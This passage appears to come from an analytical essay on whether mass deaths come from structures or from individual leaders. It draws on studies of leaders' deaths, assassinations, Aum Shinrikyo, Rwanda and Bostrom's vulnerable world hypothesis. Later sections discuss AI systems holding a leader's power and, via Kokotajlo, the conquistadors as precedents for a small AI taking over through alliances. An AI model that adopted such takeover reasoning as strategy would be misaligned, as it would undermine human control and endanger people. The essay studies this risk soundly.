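Meng and colleagues point out that more than 60% of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in countries without market economies, including North Korea in the 1990s. Similar disasters under three different rulers suggest that the system mattered a great deal. But all three countries were also dictatorships in which one man could silence bad news, so the comparison can't separate the effect of state control over food from that of having such a ruler.

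Premise 1 also depends on famines that no one can study so closely. The eight on the strict list don't include Bengal in 1943, China in 1959–61 or the Soviet famine. Most of them date from earlier centuries, when there were no provincial death registers or secret harvest reports to compare. Drought may have played a larger part in them, as Mishra and colleagues found for the Indian famines of the late nineteenth century. If so, some of the eight, like the epidemics, may not fit either a structural or an agential label very well.

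## Would the deaths have happened under other leaders?

Mao and Stalin both kept taking grain after warnings of famine. Whether another ruler in the same position would have stopped is part of an older dispute about how much individuals shape history.

### Great men and historical forces

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle argued in 1840 that world history is essentially the story of what great men have done. The military historian John Keegan similarly thought that the political history of the twentieth century could be found in the biographies of Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao, Roosevelt and Churchill.

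Herbert Spencer, one of the founders of sociology, replied in 1873 that a society must make a great man before he can remake it. James Watt could not have built a steam engine among people who had no iron. Leo Tolstoy had already gone further in *War and Peace* (1869). He thought that rulers give their names to events they don't control. In his account of the Battle of Borodino, Napoleon's orders are useless because the situation has changed by the time they reach his troops.

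The philosopher William James argued against Spencer in 1880 that individuals can change history. He compared them to the chance variations in Darwin's theory of evolution. The environment decides which variations survive, but it doesn't produce them on demand. Similarly, a society may give a gifted person an opening but be unable to replace them if they die young. James asked whether Britain would have had its imperial ideal if Robert Clive, who later conquered Bengal for the East India Company, had succeeded in shooting himself as a young man in Madras.

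Spencer's argument shows that leaders need the right conditions, which James didn't deny. A structural account of mass death also requires that someone else would have done the same thing in those conditions, and Spencer doesn't show that. Carlyle's view has a different weakness, because a ruler can be decisive through stubbornness or bad judgement, as Mao arguably was in 1959. The historian Bret Devereaux points out in *Gap Week* (2026) that history often depends on "greatly incompetent men" in power.

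### Leaders who died in office

It is hard to tell how much a leader matters, because leaders often lose power because of a crisis, and the crisis might have changed the country anyway. The economists Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since such deaths come at more or less random times. They found 77 such leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and had enough economic data to study 57. The 77 include an Australian prime minister who drowned and a Sri Lankan one whose horse threw him.

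For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after. A successor may be better or worse, so they looked at the size of the change, not its direction. If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more around a leader's death than at other times in the same country. But the variance of the changes was 31% higher around the deaths.

Growth in these countries normally varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year (one standard deviation). From this and the extra 31%, Jones and Olken estimated how much difference a leader makes. With growth averaged over five years, the calculation is roughly:

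leader effect = 6 × √(0.31 / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year

This is the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average, and over ten years it would make a country about 16% richer. The calculation assumes that successive leaders are no more alike than two leaders picked at random. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats it was 2.1 points a year, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Jones and Olken think their results best fit the sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals can matter a great deal where bureaucracy and tradition don't constrain them.

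This is evidence against the view that rulers are interchangeable in the kind of government that Hitler, Stalin and Mao ran. But the effect was strong in nine autocracies without political parties and undetectable in fifteen that had them, and all three men ruled through a party. Fifteen leaders' deaths are too few to show that party dictators don't matter, though, and Mao is one of the most dramatic examples of the effect in the data.

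Showing that a particular leader mattered is also much harder than showing that leaders matter in general. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Growth varies so much for other reasons that even China's faster growth after 1976 could partly be a coincidence.

### Assassins who hit or missed

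Jones and Olken found no unusual change in conflict after leaders died naturally or by accident, but they had too few conflicts to rule one out. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007) studies assassinations instead. Attempts are not random, since they are more common in autocracies and more than twice as likely in wartime. But once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, survived in 1976 because a grenade bounced off his chest. Elser's bomb missed Hitler because he had left early to catch a train after bad weather stopped him from flying back to Berlin.

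Jones and Olken searched the archives of three American newspapers and found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Assassins used their weapons in 251 of these attempts and killed 59 leaders. Guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and bombs 7%, so their comparison of successful and failed attempts controls for weapon type.

A country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an assassin tried and failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the law. The move towards democracy was still visible ten years later but had mostly faded after twenty. When the target was a democratic leader, the assassin's success or failure made no difference to the country's institutions.

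The results for war are less clear. Whether a leader survived an assassination attempt had no detectable effect on whether a new war began. Jones and Olken remark that, taken literally, this suggests the First World War might have begun even if the attempt on Franz Ferdinand had failed. But he isn't in their data, because he was the heir and not the ruler. Among countries at peace, conflict also seemed to become more likely after failed attempts as well as successful ones. An attempt might therefore help start a war even if the target survives, or the same tensions might cause both the attempt and the war.

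Luck may have mattered more when fighting had already begun. In conflicts with 25 to 999 battle deaths a year, killing the leader made the fighting 33 percentage points more likely to intensify. In wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths, it made the war 25 percentage points less likely to continue. The evidence for both results is weak. On one of Jones and Olken's two statistical tests, results this strong would occur 13% of the time even if killing the leader made no difference. The finding about larger wars also doesn't hold up in data from 1946 onwards.

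Even so, it would be most useful to know whether leaders affect escalation. If large wars become large by escalating, as Clauset and colleagues concluded, a leader who has no effect on whether a war begins could still greatly affect how many people it kills.

### Leaders' backgrounds

If individuals matter, some kinds of leader should be more dangerous than others. Horowitz and Stam (2012) tested this in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, using the life histories of more than 2,500 leaders between 1875 and 2004. They looked at which leaders started militarised disputes, which include threats of force as well as fighting.

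Leaders who had served in the armed forces but never seen combat, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II, had about an 18% chance of starting a dispute in a given year, compared with 12% for leaders who had never served. Former rebels had about a 17% chance, compared with 11% for everyone else. A leader with both backgrounds had a 24% chance. Horowitz and Stam suggest that military service makes people comfortable with using force, while combat also teaches them the harm it does. Combat veterans were no more aggressive than average overall, but they were more aggressive in extreme autocracies and military regimes. Horowitz and Stam suggest this is because these governments tend to promote people who respond to combat by becoming more aggressive.

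Spencer might have objected that violent countries produce both rebels and wars, so a leader's rebel past only reflects the country's condition. Horowitz and Stam tried to allow for this by accounting for recent civil wars, revolutionary governments and leaders who had come to power through coups, and they still found a link between a rebel past and later disputes. This makes the objection less persuasive, but leaders' backgrounds are not random, so the evidence is weaker than that from leaders' sudden deaths.

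In *Why Leaders Fight*, the same two researchers and Cali Ellis extended the work to other parts of leaders' lives. According to their summary in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016), the book concludes that family, occupation and other experiences also shape a leader's willingness to fight. Serwer (2016), in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, thought the book should have been unnecessary, because to him Hitler obviously made a difference that another German leader might not have. That may well be true, but an average over thousands of leaders and mostly minor disputes can't confirm it.

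### Why the largest events are out of reach

This research provides little direct evidence about the events that killed 1% of humanity. The study of leaders' natural and accidental deaths starts in 1945, as the last of those events was ending. The Chinese famine came later, but Mao died fifteen years after it ended, so the comparison of growth before and after his death doesn't cover the famine. The sample also excludes the Soviet Union, so it omits Stalin's death in 1953.

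The assassination data include both world wars, but any war with more than 1,000 battle deaths counts as intense, so the Second World War counts the same as a war thousands of times smaller. Each assassination attempt also carries the same weight, whether the target was Hitler or the president of a small country at peace. This is a sensible way to find out what usually happens when a leader dies. But a few wars account for most war deaths, so leaders could make no difference to the typical war and still be responsible for most of the deaths.

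A leader's sudden death shows what happens under the next in line, who often comes from the same party or family. That is the right comparison for deciding whether a ruler was replaceable in practice, but it can't show what would have happened if the country had chosen its leaders differently.

These studies make it harder to believe that the deaths under Hitler, Stalin and Mao would have happened under almost any leader. They don't support Carlyle's view either, because a leader's influence seems to depend on how weak the constraints on that leader are. Weak constraints are structural, and they make it matter who is in charge. Stronger constraints might prevent disasters without anyone having to predict which leaders will be dangerous, but they would also hold back good leaders. Jones and Olken note that democratic institutions might have stopped Deng Xiaoping's successful reforms in China.

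### The same dispute about AI

The founders of Mechanize, an automation startup, take a position close to Spencer's. They argue that technologies are "discovered, not forged", because physical limits and economic incentives roughly fix which ones people will develop and in what order. They conclude that AI will automate the whole economy whatever anyone prefers, and that people can only choose whether to speed this up. Part of their evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents within hours of each other.

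These examples are good evidence that particular inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence about what people do with an invention. If Hall had died young, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, but it doesn't follow that every government would have used it the same way. Someone could accept that advanced AI is coming and still think a few decisions will determine whether it kills anyone.

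Critics of this determinism reply that influence is very unevenly distributed, so a small group or even one person can redirect history at the right moment. They often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false and didn't report an attack, although his instructions required him to. A more obedient officer would probably have passed on the warning, so Petrov may not have been replaceable. But his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch, and nobody knows whether they would have.

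The fact that some people have more influence than others is also not enough to support the reply. A president has far more influence than a clerk, but if every plausible president would make the same choice, it still doesn't matter who holds the office.

If an AI system held a leader's position, then on Carlyle's view almost everything would depend on the system's own aims and abilities. On Spencer's view, the system would reflect the society that built it, and rivalry with other countries would push it towards much the same decisions as a human ruler. James might have expected developers to reject systems that didn't suit them, but to fail to foresee what an unusual one would do once in power.

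No study covers an AI system in a leader's position, so evidence about human leaders can only suggest what might happen. If the pattern Jones and Olken found carried over, an AI system that had to answer to courts, a legislature and voters would change little, while one that took an autocrat's place could change a great deal. An AI autocrat also wouldn't grow old, whereas death removed both Stalin and Mao from power.

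The pattern might not hold for AI, because it also depends on how much leaders differ from one another. Two AI systems could have aims much further apart than those of any two politicians, so the choice of system might matter even in an office where it makes little difference which politician serves.

AI leaders could also be too similar for a test like Jones and Olken's to detect their influence. If many governments were led by copies of one system, replacing one copy with another would change nothing, so the test would show that leaders don't matter. Yet a single flaw could lead every copy to make the same disastrous decision. The deaths might look structural because any other copy would have done the same, even though the cause was one AI system's aims.

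## Why has no lone person killed millions?

The deadliest people known to have acted alone each killed around 150 to 220 others. In 2003 an arsonist set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. He wasn't solely responsible for that toll, since most of the victims were on a second train that stopped in the burning station with its doors shut. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his airliner in the Alps, killing the other 149 people on board. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients over more than twenty years, according to a public inquiry. A million deaths would be about 5,000 times as many as any of these men caused.

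Small groups and organisations have killed more, but nowhere near a million. Timothy McVeigh, with help from Terry Nichols, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Al-Qaeda's nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 on 11 September 2001. Thousands of attackers from Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 in Israel on 7 October 2023. Gavrilo Princip's shots in 1914 led to millions of deaths, but he had accomplices, and armies did the killing.

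### The tail of terrorist attacks

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 9,101 terrorist attacks between 1968 and mid-2006 that killed at least one person. The attacks killed 4.35 people on average, and the deadliest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. Together they killed about 40,000 people. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed that many every eight days on average.

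The sizes of terrorist attacks follow a power law, as the sizes of wars do. The fit covers the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people:

P(at least x deaths) = (x / 12)^−1.38

On this curve, attacks ten times as deadly are about 24 times as rare, whereas wars ten times as deadly are only 3.4 times as rare. Giant attacks therefore don't account for most terrorism deaths the way giant wars account for most war deaths.

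The curve gives 0.3 expected attacks as large as the 2001 attack on New York, so that attack was unlikely but not extraordinary. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) puts the chance of at least one attack that large since 1968 at 11–35%. The same curve implies an attack that kills a million people about once in 400,000 years.

That last figure deserves little trust. It comes from extending the curve to more than 360 times the size of the largest attack in the data, and it assumes that terrorists will keep using the same kinds of weapon. In *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), Clauset notes that the exponent differs between types of weapon, so a new weapon could follow a different curve. A published *Discussion* of Clauset and Woodard's paper (2014) points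 out that a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on past cases would have expected no US president to be assassinated in the next forty years, but assassins killed three.

### Do people want mass death?

Perhaps nobody has killed millions alone because hardly anyone wants to. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, most experts before 2001 accepted RAND Corporation terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins's maxim that terrorists want many people watching, not many people dead. This makes sense for groups with political aims, which can lose supporters by killing too many people.

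Everyday life also suggests that the motive is rare. Hundreds of thousands of airline pilots could crash a plane on purpose, as the Germanwings co-pilot did, but investigators have concluded or suspected that a pilot did so in only a handful of crashes. Almost any driver could steer a lorry into a crowd, and very few do. But in groups this large, even a rare motive leads to some attacks. The wish to kill a million people may be much rarer than the wish to kill a planeload.

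The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them, although some experts dispute this. If the FBI was right, the sender had far better training and equipment than most terrorists. Some of the letters included advice to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

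### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did want mass death, so it is a good test of whether motive is enough. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could avert, then one that only they would survive. He finally decided they should hasten it by attacking others. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek traces this last change to Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

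By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries. The Los Angeles Times (2001) put its reported assets at more than $1 billion. Aum tried to make biological and chemical weapons and bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium for a nuclear bomb.

The results were tiny by comparison. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. In March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026). Repeated attempts over several years to use biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, and the nuclear plans failed.

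*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, which are the source of much of what outsiders know about its weapons programmes. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, describes an organisation that bungled a difficult task. Asahara's whims helped to set its priorities. Members researched earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, lost interest quickly and paid little attention to technical problems. The head of the biological programme had studied a related subject but lacked the practical skill that comes only from doing such work. The cult also launched attacks without evidence that its weapons worked.

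Secrecy probably made this worse. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were doing. A group that hides its purpose from thousands of its members can't easily use their skills or ask them for honest criticism. Fear of the police also delayed the cult's work. When officers arrested three leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

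The police otherwise did little to stop Aum. Neighbours, parents and former members had complained about the cult for years, and a lawyer for the subway victims said the police could have prevented the attack if they had linked the cult to its earlier crimes. Aum failed mainly because of its own shortcomings and the difficulty of the task.

Analysts disagree about how reassuring Aum Shinrikyo's failure to kill on a large scale is. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons may be far harder than many had claimed. An article in *The Strategist* argues that Aum could have killed tens of thousands with a little more time or luck, though even that would be far short of a million. Bleek thinks a later group might be less inept, but he also points out that Aum faced so many obstacles that overcoming one would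 probably have left it stuck at the next.

Al-Qaeda was better organised but also failed to acquire nuclear weapons. Daly, Parachini and Rosenau found in *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* that even sophisticated terrorists looking for nuclear material had fallen for scams, and that neither money nor a friendly state guaranteed success.

### Why rulers need many hands

Rulers like Hitler and Mao needed other people to do the killing, and the Rwandan genocide gives the best idea of how many people that can take. Between April and July 1994, officials, soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority.

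Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, estimated that there were 175,000–210,000 perpetrators, or 7–8% of Hutu adults aged 18 to 54. He interviewed 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed, and only one said he had attacked alone. Straus asked how many people had taken part in their attack and how many local areas the attackers had come from. The average was 22 attackers from each *cellule*, the smallest unit of local government. He multiplied this by the 5,852 cellules where he thought genocide had occurred, which gave about 129,000 people. He then added soldiers, militiamen and people who had joined on other days, and reduced the total slightly to account for places with few attacks.

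Straus admits that the adjustments rest partly on guesswork. But a later study, *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, gives a similar figure of about 229,000–234,000 people convicted of violent offences.

Most of these people may not have killed anyone. The prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each, though those willing to confess were probably not the worst killers. Straus gives an example in which 180,000 ordinary perpetrators killed at that rate and 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots killed everyone else. The 20,000 would have killed roughly 19 people each, about 75% of the total. Even at their rate, killing a million people would take more than 50,000 killers.

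The economist Thorsten Rogall argues that the killing could not have happened so fast unless large numbers of civilians had taken part. This is compatible with Straus's example, because people who killed nobody could still search houses and fields, guard roadblocks and stop victims from escaping.

The number of helpers needed also depends on the weapons. Human Rights Watch contrasts soldiers who may each have killed dozens or hundreds of people with groups who used clubs to kill a single person. The atomic bomb greatly reduced the number of people needed for the attack, but not for the preparations. Twelve men flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima and killed tens of thousands of people within hours, but the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had employed more than 100,000 people.

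### How much does needing help restrain a ruler?

Political scientists such as Bruce Bueno de Mesquita use the term "winning coalition" for the supporters a ruler must keep to stay in power. In their theory, a ruler who depends on a large coalition, such as a majority of voters, has to provide benefits that most people share. A dictator who depends on a few generals, officials and party bosses can buy their loyalty with money and jobs, even while his policies kill people outside the coalition. A dictator therefore needs help to commit mass murder but doesn't need most people's consent.

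People further down the chain of command can refuse, but a few refusals make little difference when others are ready to take over. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who didn't feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at first, although others dropped out once the shooting had begun. The battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

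Refusing was more dangerous in Rwanda, where the killers also murdered Hutus who wouldn't take part. Most Hutu adults never joined in, but by Straus's count the genocide still reached 133 communes, the districts above the cellules. It spared only one commune under government control. Aum's leaders also used violence to prevent defection. They killed a member who tried to leave, and members who had helped with earlier crimes had good reason to fear the police.

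Disobedience works better when a ruler is losing power. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked against the order, and many officials and officers ignored it. According to coalition theory, supporters have little reason to stay loyal to a ruler who will soon be unable to reward or punish them.

The need for helpers also limits which plans can succeed. A government that murders a minority can offer its supporters the victims' property, but someone who plans to kill everyone has nothing to offer them. Asahara got around this by promising his followers that they would survive. A ruler who could replace human helpers with AI systems would not need to bribe them or make them promises.

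### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if mass killing required less help and skill. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there might be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that physicists had discovered how to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, although no single person could easily destroy hundreds.

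Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or an equally bad event such as a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably prevent every dangerous act, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems together. People also have very different motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

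The expected number of attackers is roughly:

attackers = people with the means × share of them willing to attack

Suppose one person in a million is willing to kill millions. If 1,000 people have the means, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If 100 million people have the means, the expected number is 100, even though people are no more violent.

In such a world, lone agents would cause mass deaths, so premise 2 would be false. The deaths would still support a structural conclusion, because stopping one attacker would save a city but others would follow, as with the skiers and the avalanche.

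Bostrom's reasoning is weaker if people who are able to attack tend to be less willing, because his multiplication assumes they are as likely to attack as anyone else. People who can finish a difficult technical project may have more to lose, and the obedience that held Aum together probably made its members worse engineers. This objection is good when a weapon still takes skill and teamwork, but it barely applies to the glass-and-battery bomb, which almost anyone could make.

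New technology can also improve defences. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability could end if protection became affordable, but he doubts that this is possible for every weapon. The hypothesis also includes no date, so the absence of a black ball so far can't refute it. He doesn't claim to know whether it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The remedy may be as dangerous as the problem. Bostrom thinks the world would need very effective preventive policing, including constant surveillance, to stop the glass-and-battery kind of threat. But governments have killed vastly more people than terrorists have. A government that could watch everyone could also find officials planning to disobey it, which would weaken one of the few limits on what a murderous ruler can do.

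### Means or motive?

Killing millions of people alone takes both means and motive, so there is no clear way to say how much each explains why nobody has done it. It is easier to consider changing one at a time. If there had been ten groups like Aum instead of one, there would probably have been more attacks on the scale of the Tokyo subway attack, but none that killed a million people. If everyone had been able to build a cheap weapon that could kill a million people, someone would probably have used one by now.

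This suggests that lone people have not killed millions mainly because they lacked the means, at least since 1945, when the most destructive weapons have belonged to states. Few have tried because few want to. The rarity of that motive probably gives good protection while only a few hundred specialists could carry out such an attack, but much less if millions of people could. The estimate for motive is less certain than the one for capability, because nobody has yet had the means to kill millions without help and had to decide whether to use them.

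## Have small groups ever overpowered much larger societies?

Nobody has killed millions of people alone, but in the sixteenth century a few hundred Spaniards helped bring down the Aztec and Inca empires, which ruled millions. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo treats these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. If a small group with good plans can defeat institutions far stronger than itself, a purely structural account of history is incomplete.

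Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, responds to the view that one actor would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take it over. He had heard versions of this view from two other AI researchers, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. On this view, a conqueror must either start as a major power, such as the United States or China, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI system in a single laboratory would start with almost no resources, so it would need something like godlike technology to win.

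### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, because his expedition was illegal. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the capital that summer. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native soldiers and captured the city.

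Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He met the emperor, Atahualpa, under a promise of peace, captured him in an ambush and gave orders through him for months. He then killed Atahualpa and allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards needed another forty years to defeat the last resistance.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, captured ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He wanted to control the sea trade between Asia and Europe, not to rule the countries around the ports. In several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

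Kokotajlo argues that modest advantages in technology and strategy were enough for small groups to overpower much larger societies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he pointed out that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was nearly as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country better. He guesses that the Spaniards and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this before. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports along the African coast.

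The example of the 500 warriors is less convincing than it seems, because local men would have belonged to one of Mexico's rival cities, and the other cities might have refused to follow them. The Spaniards had no old enemies there, which may have helped them as much as their experience did.

### How modest were the advantages?

Some historians think the gap in technology between the Spaniards and the Aztecs was large. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Camilla Townsend argues that it was enough to ensure a Spanish victory. She includes ships, navigation tools and printing presses in the Spaniards' advantage, as well as steel, crossbows and horses. She rejects the old story that the Aztecs took the newcomers for gods, and thinks they quickly understood the gap and responded to it intelligently.

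Part of this disagreement is about what to count as an advantage. Kokotajlo looks mostly at weapons, which did not make the Spaniards invincible. But ships gave the Spaniards a base across the sea that the Aztecs couldn't attack, so Spain could replace an army lost in Mexico, while a single defeat could destroy the Aztec state. That seems a large advantage, even if Spanish weapons were only somewhat better.

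The Portuguese had less of a lead. In *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. He thinks they dominated the Indian Ocean largely because the big Asian states cared about land and paid little attention to war and trade at sea. The Portuguese often lost when a strong state opposed them. Chinese fleets drove them off in 1521 and 1522, and Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513.

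### Disease

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett objected that epidemics had destroyed both American empires and that skill and weapons had relatively little to do with their fall. He noted that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than the Aztecs'. Africans had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried, and tropical diseases killed Europeans.

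Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, a point that Imperial & Global Forum's *Conquerors* (2016) also makes. He added that disease couldn't have made enough difference in the Americas. If a small force defeats a society 10,000 times its size after disease has cut that society's strength by 90%, it has still beaten the equivalent of one 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising. Barnett answered that strength doesn't fall in proportion to population, because a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command and then hardly be able to fight.

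Kokotajlo accepted for a time that his conclusion might hold only in "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew this qualification after reading three history books on the subject.

The order of events in Mexico partly supports each side. Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, a state at war with the Aztecs, and taken Moctezuma hostage before smallpox arrived, so disease can't explain how he got that far. But the Aztecs then drove him out, inflicting heavy losses, and he won only after the epidemic. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, it struck Tenochtitlan while he was regrouping and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the previous emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro came. Two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war, which Pizarro exploited.

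So Kokotajlo's caveat was probably right, at least for the Americas. But as he pointed out, it weakens his argument only slightly, because civil wars and rebellions are common even without a plague.

The epidemic of 1519–20 is also one of the 17 events on Steinhardt's strict list. The Spanish force that came to arrest Cortés seems to have brought it, but any later ship could have brought it too. Cortés planned and led the conquest of Tenochtitlan, but the epidemic killed more people without anyone directing it.

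### Who was using whom?

Kokotajlo says native allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he gives figures of 80,000 allies and 1,000 Spaniards against 80,000–300,000 Aztec warriors. The armies in this decisive battle may therefore have been similar in size, and almost everyone in both was from Mexico.

The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without these allies. Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades. It fought the Spaniards when they first arrived, then gave them food, refuge and tens of thousands of soldiers. Mexican empires usually taxed the states they defeated and left them to govern themselves, so Tlaxcala's leaders had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed.

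In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall reports that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. He went further in a later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the same title, Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula on the way. The review says he also describes Cortés as a mediocrity whose later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly. If Restall is right, superior cunning would explain little of the Spanish victory.

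ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that Restall attributes the Aztecs' defeat to disease and Spanish steel as well as political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico.

In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards beat massive empires. Most of the historians reviewed ask instead how the many different groups came to fight together, each for its own reasons.

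Kokotajlo doesn't think the allies weaken his argument. In his talk he described military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which a conqueror persuades people to obey and each victory brings more allies for the next battle. This is a good answer to the objection that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else. But it assumes that the Spaniards were using the Tlaxcalans, even though the Tlaxcalans had been trying to defeat the Aztecs long before Cortés came.

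The aftermath is better evidence for Kokotajlo's argument. The Spaniards broke their treaties and ended up ruling their allies too, although Tlaxcala bargained for partial self-government. But skill may not have been the main reason, because epidemics kept killing native people while more Spaniards kept arriving by ship.

### Support from home

Kokotajlo says the conquerors succeeded more or less without support from home, and calls them "non-state entities conquering states". He has a point, since Cortés was defying his superiors and the Spaniards in Peru fought a civil war among themselves. Restall agrees that the conquistadors were free agents whom later writers portrayed as royal soldiers.

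They received reinforcements, though. The force that came to arrest Cortés replaced the men he lost. In Peru, the Inca ruler Manco Inca rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but still couldn't retake Cuzco, so Pizarro had much more support than his original 168 men. Kokotajlo accepts that Albuquerque had more help from home than Cortés and Pizarro did, and that those two may have got their audiences with the emperors because they claimed to represent a great king.

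### The expeditions that failed

Anyone can find three successful conquerors in history, so Kokotajlo had to show that he hadn't chosen only the successes. He argued that three such conquests by people from one small region within thirty years could hardly be a coincidence. He also says he started with only Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar case, and found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching.

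That was a fair test of whether other successes existed, but it couldn't show how often such attempts succeed, because he was looking for a success. When someone later asked him about failures, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If the conquests of Mexico and Peru are the only successes, that makes two out of 8–14 attempts, or 14–25%. Kokotajlo would leave out the failures because those parties never found an empire to attack, which would make the rate two out of two. There are too few cases for either figure to be reliable, and counting lesser conquests would change both.

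Some small Spanish expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had come to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. In 1570 Spanish missionaries settled in what is now Virginia with a converted native man, Paquiquineo, as their translator. According to The New York Review of Books, he led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans, and Philip II of Spain cancelled further exploration of that coast.

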